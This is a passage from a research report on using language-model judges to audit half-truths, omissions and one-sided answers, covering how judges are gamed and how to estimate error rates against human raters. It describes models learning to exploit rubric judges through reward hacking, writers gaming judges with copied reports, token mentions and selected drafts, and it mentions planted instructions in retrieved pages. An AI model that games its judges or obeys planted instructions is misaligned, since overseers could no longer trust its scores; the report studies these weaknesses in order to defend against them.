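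DeepTRACE's rule would handle a question with a false premise even worse. A correct answer to "Why is the Earth flat?" contains no statement that agrees with the question, so the rule would class it as one-sided. ProCon's questions are less extreme, but the published rates still combine answers that only agree with the user, which may show that a system tells people what they want to hear, with answers that only disagree, which may be justified corrections.

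A commentary hosted by the National Education Policy Center makes a similar objection to OpenAI's evaluation, saying that nobody needs both sides of flat-Earth theory or Holocaust denial. OpenAI's definition partly answers this by requiring balance only where more than one viewpoint is legitimate. But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and that decision can be politically biased.

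Giving two sides equal space is not neutral, even on a question of values. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate position between left and right is itself a political position. An answer split between two parties' views may also leave out a third view.

Asking users whether an answer seems slanted would avoid relying on the companies' own judges. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. But users may not notice that an answer omits an argument if they have never heard it.

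An auditor should decide what each question requires before reading any answers. On a factual question with strong evidence for one answer, the chatbot should state that answer and any exception that would change what a reader does. On a question of values, it should include the main arguments on each side, though not necessarily at equal length. Many questions mix facts and values and need to be split. For example, a question about banning cars from a city centre involves both whether the ban would reduce pollution, which is factual, and whether cleaner air justifies making the centre harder to reach, which depends on people's values. Two people should classify the questions independently, and the auditor should report results separately for those they classify differently.

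## How judges can be gamed and what makes it harder

The detection rates in the previous sections come from texts whose writers were not trying to get past a model judge. A campaign that wants its claims rated true has a reason to try, as does a company that wants its AI scribe's notes to pass an audit, or a developer that trains a chatbot on a judge's scores. They may control the evidence the judge finds, the wording of the text, the training of the model that writes it, or the sample an auditor sees. Researchers have measured the effects in several of these cases, but mostly with judges of truth or general quality, so applying the results to omissions takes some guesswork.

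### Copies of one report

Someone who can't change the facts may still be able to change how often a version of them appears online. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether judges treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges could not already know the answers, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many claims they accepted with reports.

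| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies marked as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. The number of outlets also mattered, since Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim backed by a single report, so more copies could do little to increase its acceptance.

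Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the note too much weight, rejecting every claim marked this way, including true ones. When given one unmarked report, it accepted 64% of the false claims. A mistaken label could therefore lead it to reject accurate news.

Prior knowledge gives some protection. When false claims contradicted facts that the models probably knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. But with three copies, phi4 also accepted only 20% of genuine changes to familiar facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 11%. Such a judge may not accept a missing fact that is newer than its training data.

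Duplication is also common without any intent to deceive. Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The duplication resulted mostly from wire services, shared ownership and syndication.

The facts stated in a half-truth are already correct, so the likely harm from copies is that they crowd out the missing fact. RADAR, for example, uses the 20 passages that its search ranks highest. If copies of one favourable report fill most of those places, the missing fact may never reach the judge. Nobody appears to have measured this, but the risk is a good reason to remove copies before choosing the passages.

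Metales and colleagues tested a safeguard of this kind, which groups reports that appear to be copies and shows the judge only the earliest from each group. They inserted claims into real news articles and ran the grouping program on them. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%. This result is partly circular, because the same program had found those copies.

The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. Comparing the wording caught none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second test, which checks whether a later report adds any new names or figures, caught most of them, and phi4's acceptance fell from 67% to 14%. Grouping also removed some of the repetition behind true claims and reduced acceptance of those claims by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

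The second test detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details. Grouping also did not help against outlets that coordinated on a false claim without copying each other.

Retrieved pages can also contain planted instructions addressed to the model, so a system should treat everything it retrieves as material to assess, never as commands.

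### Verdicts that don't depend on the evidence

If a judge answers from memory, its accuracy on familiar claims is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges do this. A judge gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this four times. A judge that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information".

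The table shows results on FEVER, a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, give the share of a model's original accuracy that remained after the deletions (lower is better).

| Judge | Accuracy with all the evidence | Remaining after one deletion | Remaining after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
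| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with deleted evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. A judge can be right to keep its verdict after one supporting sentence is deleted, because the document may contain others. By the fourth deletion, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B had almost entirely stopped giving the original verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B had not, which is harder to explain unless they were relying on memory.

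Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, but the model then gave nearly the same verdicts whether or not it had the evidence, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

The safeguard is to train on examples whose evidence has been removed and whose correct answer is "not enough information". This fixed the problem on FEVER and largely fixed it on three other collections, though accuracy on climate claims was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues did not test omissions, but an auditor could easily run a similar check on a judge of clinical notes by deleting a patient's allergy from the transcript and seeing whether the judge still reports it missing from the note.

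### Mentioning a fact without changing the impression

A writer who knows that a judge looks for particular facts can mention them briefly without changing the overall impression. The politician in the unemployment example could add that "some" of the new jobs are part-time. A judge that only checks for a mention of part-time work would find one, but listeners would still not know that most of the new jobs are part-time.

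There is evidence that judges give credit too easily, though no study cited here measures this tactic on half-truths. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge decided that an answer met a requirement and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36%, the answer met only part of the requirement. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness without any gaming, when judges passed notes in which a fact removed from one section was still mentioned in another.

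More specific requirements should make the judge harder to game. "Most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work" is harder to satisfy with a token mention than "mentions part-time work". The judge could also decide separately whether a reader of the whole text would still draw the misleading conclusion. This would combine a presence check with TRACER's materiality test, but nobody has tested the combination against writers who are trying to pass the judge's checks.

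### Length, hedging and apparent balance

A writer might also try to please the judge with style, such as by making the text longer, but the evidence that judges reward length is mixed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each of the five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used a single test and warns against generalising from it.

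Reward models, which developers train to score answers, also differ in their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on maths problems. Four were less accurate when the correct answer was the wordy one, and the fifth was much more accurate. Anyone using a judge therefore has to test that judge for length bias.

Hedging doesn't reliably help either. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama model rated hedged job interview answers lower than confident ones with the same technical content. But a scoring rule can reward hedging. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines legal models rewarded in training for surface features of their answers, such as length and number of citations. Under that rule, an answer that never commits to a conclusion can score as high as a correct one. The paper proposes adding a reward for correctness and supports this with a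 formal argument and an estimate of how large the reward should be.

Vague answers can look balanced because they say so little. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) warns in its grading instructions about short, generic answers and about answers that list facts on both sides but avoid any assessment. To counter both, it scores helpfulness alongside neutrality. The one-sidedness rule in DeepTRACE has no accompanying helpfulness score.

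### Training a model to satisfy the judge

Training can find and exploit a judge's weaknesses automatically, even if nobody knows what they are. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge often uses a rubric, which here means a weighted list of requirements for each question. If the judge gives credit for the wrong things, the model learns to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking.

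Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions in this way, with one judge scoring the answers. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regularly graded the same answers with the same rubrics. When the training judge had only just begun to credit a requirement, the researchers checked whether all three stronger models rejected that credit, and counted the cases where they did.

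With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Using the more accurate gpt-oss-120b reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. The share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The rubrics caused a further problem. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to correctness or things to avoid. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the better judge over the original model on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

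Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for accuracy, relevance and overall quality, and almost three points lower for conciseness. The answers had become longer and contained more false statements. These ratings came from models, not people. Each training setup ran only once, but the pattern was similar in all four main runs.

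This matters for omissions because enumerate-then-check also rewards a text for what it contains. If a company trained its AI scribe to pass Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline, the scribe might learn to write long notes that include every listed fact along with some invented ones, which the pipeline is poor at detecting.

Some weaknesses in a judge take longer to exploit than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge biases, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. The model trained on the judge's scores learned to exploit the bias in six of eight setups, after 68 to 478 training steps. On a health benchmark, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

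The model tended to find a bias in the judge sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature. If this holds more generally, a judge that gives credit for any mention of the other side would be especially easy to exploit, because balanced answers nearly always include one.

Even without any training, a company can exploit a judge by generating several drafts and releasing one that passes. The single-prompt judge that Fox and colleagues tested caught 36.9% of omissions. If its verdicts on three incomplete drafts were independent, at least one would pass 95% of the time (1 − 0.369³). The real figure would probably be lower, because drafts that omit the same fact are likely to get similar verdicts, but it would still be higher than the 63% for one draft.

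### Choosing what the auditor sees

An organisation under audit can also choose which outputs to hand over. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed an automated decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest details, so it should have given her the second explanation.

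The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one:

> rankₓ(e) > 1

Here x is the applicant's case and e is the explanation given. The ranking includes every explanation the lender's models and methods could have produced, ordered by the lender's real criterion. What an auditor can detect depends on how much of this the lender discloses.

- With the full code, settings and stated criterion, the auditor can rerun the procedure and check whether each explanation comes out on top. This cannot reveal other methods that the lender tried and kept quiet about, or a criterion chosen after seeing the results.
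- With only part of the procedure, the auditor often can't tell selection from chance. In 25 of 100 paired runs, explanations that avoided sensitive details changed fewer details on average than unrestricted ones, so they looked better by the stated criterion.
- With only the explanations, and no limits on the possible models, methods and criteria, Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible. One better explanation would expose the selection, but the auditor has no way to rule out that one exists.

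The number of cases checked matters even with full access. In one experiment, the provider secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. The first 10 cases were consistent with its stated criterion, but eight of the first 100 were not. If 8% of cases reveal the selection, a random sample of 10 would miss it 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

The proof is about explanations of automated decisions and does not apply directly to news reports or chatbot answers. An omission from a clinical note is easier to prove because the auditor has the transcript. But if a company gives an auditor 50 balanced answers from its own chatbot, the auditor faces much the same problem, since the company may have generated 500 and kept the best. The auditor should instead choose the questions and the number of runs in advance, and count every answer.

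A company that runs its own judge can inflate its scores through the examples it puts in the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt while keeping the answers being judged the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy of the system under test by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. When rejections outnumbered acceptances by the same margin, they did not have the opposite effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, although the judge's verdicts on individual answers were still unreliable. An outside auditor therefore needs to see the judge's full prompt as well as its scores.

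### Matching safeguards to weaknesses

| Weakness | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies look like separate sources | Group reports by origin | Metales and colleagues tested it with false claims; it fails against coordinated sources |
| The judge answers from memory | Train it on examples with the evidence removed | Deng and colleagues tested it on true and false claims, not omissions |
| The text influences what the judge looks for | List the facts before seeing the text | Fox and colleagues use it in their pipeline but have not tested it against gaming |
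| A model learns to exploit its training judge | Use a stronger judge | Mahmoud and colleagues found fewer wrongly credited requirements, but not zero |
| A developer prepares for known test items | Keep some items undisclosed | Mostly argument |
| The audited party selects the evidence or the outputs | Have the auditor collect them | Hinns and colleagues show why it is needed but do not test it on texts |
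| The text has a fault that no rule covers | Have people check a sample | Mostly argument |

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives some support to listing the facts first. Its judges were inconsistent when they compared different pairs of answers to the same question, and became substantially more consistent when they wrote down their criteria first and used them for every pair. A writer who sees a fixed list or can guess what is on it can still game it.

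Undisclosed items help because a developer can't train on them directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea during training by hiding a random selection of the requirements at each step, so that, as *RubricArmor* (2026) puts it, the model "never optimizes the same rubric twice". This makes the quirks of one list harder to learn, but it doesn't add requirements that the list lacks. In an audit, the questions don't stay secret, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what people send it. An auditor therefore needs new questions for each round.

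Having the auditor gather the evidence is the most important safeguard against omissions. If an AI scribe's vendor supplies an edited transcript, even a perfect judge will miss whatever the vendor removed, so the auditor needs the original recording or an independent transcript of it. For public claims, the auditor should run the searches, including some based on the implied conclusion, and record the queries so that someone else can check for cherry-picking.

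Human spot checks can find faults that these rules don't cover, provided that people also read texts the judge has passed. Checking only the flagged texts would measure false alarms but not missed omissions. If 5% of the passed texts have a serious omission, a reviewer who always recognises one needs a random sample of 59 passed texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Real reviewers miss some, so the sample should be larger. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the models' particular difficulty with missing facts.

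## Whether a model can replace human raters in an audit

An auditor could use a model judge in one of three ways: to pick out texts for people to read, to help estimate how often a chatbot or AI scribe misleads, or to rule on a single text without human review. In the first use, the judge can make many mistakes, because a person reads each flagged text before anyone acts on it. In the second, the auditor can correct the estimate as long as they know how often the judge makes mistakes. In the third, a mistake affects a particular writer or patient, and correcting the overall estimate doesn't fix the ruling on their text.

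The single-prompt judge that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2% on their benchmark. Most of the calculations below use those two figures as an example and assume that 10% of the audited notes have an omission.

### What a flag is worth when omissions are rare

Call the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the true rate of omissions p. The judge then flags this share of the texts:

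> q = dp + f(1 − p)

The first term covers the omissions it catches and the second covers its false alarms. In the example, q is 0.369 × 0.10 + 0.062 × 0.90, or 9.3%. Precision is dp / q, which is 40%. The same judge looks much better or worse at other true rates:

| True rate of omissions | Texts flagged | Flags that are right | Passed texts that have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 11% | 1.4% |
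| 5% | 7.7% | 24% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 15.4% | 72% | 22.4% |

A precision of 40% is quite good for sorting. A reviewer with time to read 93 notes out of 1,000 would find about 37 omissions by reading the flagged ones, but only about nine by reading 93 at random. The other 63 omissions are in the notes that the judge passed, so the reviewer can't assume those notes are free of omissions.

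A judge with these figures is far from accurate enough to rule on single notes. Its flags are wrong more often than right, and a note that passes still has a 7% chance of containing an omission, compared with 10% before judging. For nine flags in ten to be right at this detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.5%. Showing that a judge had reached that level would take about 650 correct notes in a row without a false alarm. Judges of political claims have the same problem. For example, a website that published RADAR's verdicts without checking them would accuse many honest speakers.

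### Working back from flags to a true rate

The simplest way to estimate how often a system misleads is to report the share of its outputs that the judge flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as varying the prompt or taking a vote.

In the example, the flagged share (9.3%) is close to the true rate (10%) by luck, because the 56 false alarms nearly offset the 63 missed omissions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for this bias. For this judge, it implies that the flagged share is right on average only when the true rate is 8.9%, and is too high below that rate and too low above it. If a vendor halved its omissions from 10% to 5%, the flagged share would fall only from 9.3% to 7.7%, which would hide most of the improvement.

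An auditor who knows d and f can correct for this by solving the first equation for p:

> p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Here the corrected estimate is (0.0927 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062), or 10%. The correction removes the bias but increases random error, because dividing by 0.307 more than triples any error in q. With 1,000 judged notes, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points if perfect human raters had labelled the same notes.

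Another way to express the loss is to ask how many perfect human labels, m, would be as informative as n judged notes. Setting the variances of the two estimates equal gives:

> m = n × p(1 − p)(d − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

For n = 1,000, m is about 101, so roughly nine-tenths of the information is lost even if the auditor knows d and f exactly.

In practice, nobody replaces human raters with a model in an audit. This judge's false-alarm rate on the benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 12.3%. If an auditor observed the same flagged share of 9.3%, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would imply that 18% of notes have an omission, while a rate of 12.3% would give an impossible estimate below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that the labelled sample needed to estimate these rates precisely grows substantially as a judge's performance approaches chance, and most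 judges of omissions are not far above chance.

Some published audit results, such as DeepTRACE's figures for one-sided answers, can't be corrected for the judge's errors because nobody has measured its error rates.

### Correcting the judge with a human-labelled sample

The formula above relies on error rates from some earlier test. An auditor can instead have people label a random sample of the texts under audit and use it to correct the judge directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. For a rate, the calculation is short:

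> estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled texts + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge flags 9.3% of 10,000 notes that nobody has read. People label a random sample of another 500 notes and find omissions in 52 of them (10.4%), while the judge flags 45 of those 500 (9.0%). The judge is 1.4 points too low on the sample, so the auditor adds 1.4 points to 9.3% and gets 10.7%. (These counts are invented.)

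This removes the judge's bias, but it can give a less precise answer than the human labels alone. The judge in the example disagrees with the truth on about 12% of notes, and the correction inherits the variation from those disagreements. Matching the precision of 500 human labels used alone would take about 660 labels, however many other notes the judge read. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it with a weight, λ:

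> tuned estimate = λ × (corrected estimate) + (1 − λ) × (human rate on the sample)

λ is close to 1 with a good judge and 0 with a useless one, in which case the estimate uses only the human labels. The best value here is about 0.31, which would give a tuned estimate of 10.5%, close to the 10.4% that people found by themselves.

How much the judge helps depends on its correlation with the truth, ρ. With unlimited judged texts, each human label in the tuned method is worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. For this judge, ρ is about 0.32, so ρ² is about 0.10 and the auditor saves at most about 10% of the human labels. The earlier figure of 101 labels per 1,000 judged notes is this ρ² multiplied by 1,000. Estimating a 10% rate to within three percentage points takes about 384 human labels without the judge and 345 with it.

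*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for the number of human labels an audit needs, and warns that treating a model's predictions as human labels makes a sample look more informative than it is. An auditor who makes this mistake will label too few texts. In the example, counting the judge's verdicts on 10,000 notes as the truth gives a narrow interval, from 8.7% to 9.8%, that excludes the true rate of 10%.

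All these methods correct the judge towards the human labels, whatever their quality. If the raters notice only half of the omissions and raise no false alarms, the estimate will be near 5% when the true rate is 10%, and the confidence interval will not reflect this error.

### Limits on what any correction can save

A better correction method would not help much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned one when the verdicts are yes-or-no, people label a random sample, and the method uses no other information about the texts. Only a judge that correlates better with the truth can therefore raise the limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²).

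They also prove that a judge can save at most half of the labels when it is right less often than the system it evaluates. The clinical example meets this condition, since the scribe gets 90% of its notes right and the judge gives the right verdict on 88%. The real saving can be far smaller than half, as it is in this example.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models of 2024 evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead consistently helped, so an auditor should keep them.

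A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human rating work. A program that passed every note would contribute nothing, yet it would be right on 90% of them, compared with the clinical judge's 88%. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen at any level of agreement below 100%.

Agreement with human raters is also a poor guide for comparing systems, because a judge may score some systems more harshly than others. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when its answers were used as the key, the ranking of the ten best models was badly wrong. A buyer comparing two AI scribes should therefore use human labels of each scribe's output to correct the judge's scores for that scribe.

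An audit can save somewhat more human ratings by sampling separately from different groups of texts, or by having the model judge a task that is much easier to check than to do. Checking a note against one named fact may be such a task, but current evidence suggests that finding which facts a whole note lacks is not.

### Statistical tests for replacing a rater

Another approach is to test whether the model does the job as well as the people it would replace. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to do this that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts.

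The test leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each marked the same notes for omissions. The auditor first leaves out Ana and checks, note by note, whether the model or Ana agrees better with Ben and Carla. A tie counts for both. This gives two rates, the share of notes on which the model does at least as well as Ana and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. The model wins against Ana if

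> model's rate > Ana's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that people cost more, so a model slightly worse than Ana may still be the better choice. The auditor repeats this for Ben and Carla, corrects for having run three tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten collections of human ratings. At least one model passed on nine of the ten. The commercial models, such as GPT-4o, did better than the open ones. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, but step-by-step reasoning and combining several judges did not help as much.

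The test compares the model with human raters rather than with the correct answers, so a program that never flags an omission can pass it. Suppose 10% of notes have an omission, each rater independently catches 30% of them, and nobody raises a false alarm. The program ties with Ana on every note she doesn't flag. When she does flag an omission, Ben and Carla have both missed it 49% of the time, and the program then agrees with them better than she does. She agrees with them better only when both have caught it, which happens 9% of the time. The same is true for Ben and Carla, so the program beats all three raters and passes the test.

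Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant for unbalanced labels, but balance alone wouldn't solve this problem. Even if half of the notes had omissions, the silent program would still pass, because most raters would miss each one. If each rater caught 80% of the omissions, the program would clearly fail on a balanced set with an allowance of ten points. The test therefore depends on how well the raters catch omissions, and they need the source document and enough time to check it.

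*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to collections in which different people rated different texts. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each text, replaces one with the model's rating, and measures agreement within the group. The model passes if agreement is not meaningfully worse than among people alone. About 100 texts are often enough for the test. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

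A model can also pass this test by preserving agreement that was low to begin with. The people who judged paltering for Liang and colleagues barely agreed with one another. Replacing one of them with a model could hardly lower agreement, so passing on that task would be weak evidence that the model recognises paltering.

### Notes from commercial scribes

A judge validated on one set of texts may behave quite differently on another. Fox and colleagues tested this with 261 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. The notes come from a companion study in which 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Of the 261, 87 had a verified omission, and the other 174 came from the notes in which repeated searches had found nothing wrong. The consultations were acted or written for research, so the notes are not records of real patients.

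Each judge ran once with its benchmark rule unchanged. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Benchmark | Commercial notes, same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 8.3%, 6.5% | 29.9%, 9.8% |
| Pipeline with the rule about critical facts | 24.6%, 2.7% | 51.7%, 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9%, 6.2% | 85.1%, 44.2% |

No threshold carried over from the benchmark to the commercial notes. The single prompt relies on correct notes scoring exactly 10 out of 10. At least 90% of correct benchmark notes did so in each run, compared with 55.8% of the commercial notes in which nobody had found a fault. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each commercial note and 1.1 from each benchmark note. Ordinary notes leave out more than the carefully repaired benchmark notes, and this affects both judges' results.

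If 10% of such notes had an omission, the single prompt would flag about 48% of all such notes. An auditor who put that share into the correction formula with the benchmark's d and f would get an impossible true rate of 137%.

The single prompt became usable when Fox and colleagues reset its threshold to flag only notes that scored below 8. It then detected 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The whole-note judge at its original rule detected a similar share (29.9%) but had nearly twice the false-alarm rate (9.8%). At a true rate of 10%, the recalibrated single prompt would have a precision of about 41%, and 1,000 of its verdicts would be worth about 90 human labels, close to the benchmark result. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Fox and colleagues chose the threshold on the same notes they used to measure the prompt's performance. They did not recalibrate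 the pipeline.

One new threshold may not be enough, because the single prompt's false-alarm rate under its original rule ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. Changing the model mattered less. The pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions on the held-back benchmark notes when a Gemini-family model did the fact-by-fact checks, compared with 20.6% before, with the same single false alarm.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The 174 notes are clean only by the standard of the original search, which also used language models. When the team varied the instructions for reviewing notes, the share with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. The pipeline's flags have some independent support. It flagged 45 of the notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it named a fact that matched the one found earlier, based on a rough comparison of wording.

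### How well people find omissions

Human raters also miss errors. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Another summary, by the medical reference service epocrates, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately, and that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

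Fox and colleagues estimate that the physicians detected about a quarter to a third of omissions. The single prompt's 36.9% on the benchmark looks slightly better, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the physicians were answering messages and had no source document to compare with the draft, while the judge had the full transcript and no other task.

People found a larger share of omissions in studies that were closer to an audit. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but they were looking for missing words in a report, which is easier than noticing a missing fact. Fox and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these readers, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or models are better. The figures do suggest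 that an auditor should give raters the source and should not treat one person's reading as the truth.

People also disagree about which problems are real. In a study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.24. In another study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Without a third source to check against, that gap could mean that the clinicians missed errors, that the automated reviewer reported errors that weren't there, or that the two applied different standards.

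There is less evidence for political claims. No study cited here measures how often two professional fact-checkers would independently rate the same claim Half True. The closest evidence is the kappa of 0.619 for all four AVeriTeC labels together, and Xu's practice round, in which two reviewers agreed slightly less than chance on which claims deserved a conflicting verdict. The labels in PolitiFact-Hidden come from PolitiFact's published ratings, so when a judge disagrees with a label, it may be wrong, or another fact-checker might agree with it.

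### The case for replacement and the case against

Cost is the strongest argument for replacing human raters. With three runs per note, the single prompt costs about $0.14 per note. Judging 1,000 notes would cost about $138 and yield as much information as 101 perfect human labels, or $1.37 per label. A doctor's label would cost more than that because the doctor has to read a transcript and a note.

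But this price holds only if the auditor already knows d and f for these particular notes, and estimating them requires human labels. Suppose the auditor pays for 500 human labels and uses the tuned correction. Running the judge on those notes and 2,000 others would cost about $345 and add the equivalent of 44 human labels, or about $8 per label. Running it on 10,000 others instead of 2,000 would cost about $1,450 and add the equivalent of 53, or about $27 per label. Judging a modest number of extra notes may be worth the money, but the returns shrink quickly.

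Consistency is another argument for models. Across the eight whole-note designs, repeated runs gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, and a model doesn't get tired towards the end of a batch. But a judge can be consistently wrong. Repeating the pipeline's check, for example, would not help detect a fact that is missing from its main place but mentioned elsewhere. People's mistakes differ more from one person to the next, so a second reader is useful. If two readers each caught half of the omissions independently, they would catch three-quarters between them.

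The low human detection rates are a reason to improve human review, but they don't by themselves justify replacing it. Every method in this section for showing that a judge works starts from human labels. If those labels are poor, an auditor can't tell a judge that misses omissions from one that finds what people overlooked. When the judge and the raters disagree, a more careful reader can check the source to decide which is right. This may reveal faults in the original labels as well as in the judge.

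An audit can divide the work between a model judge and human raters. The judge screens every text and lists possible omissions, and people check those flags along with a random sample of the texts it passed. Checking a specific fact is quick. The physician on Fox and colleagues' team got through 70 items, most of them single facts or verdicts, in 58 minutes. Checking the random sample takes longer, but it is needed to find what the judge misses.

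### A validation procedure

An auditor can use the following steps to decide whether a particular judge is good enough for a particular job.

1. **Define the job and the pass mark in advance.** For sorting, set a minimum detection rate and the number of flags that reviewers can handle. For an estimate, set the margin of error. For rulings on single texts, set a minimum precision at the lowest true rate the audit is likely to meet.
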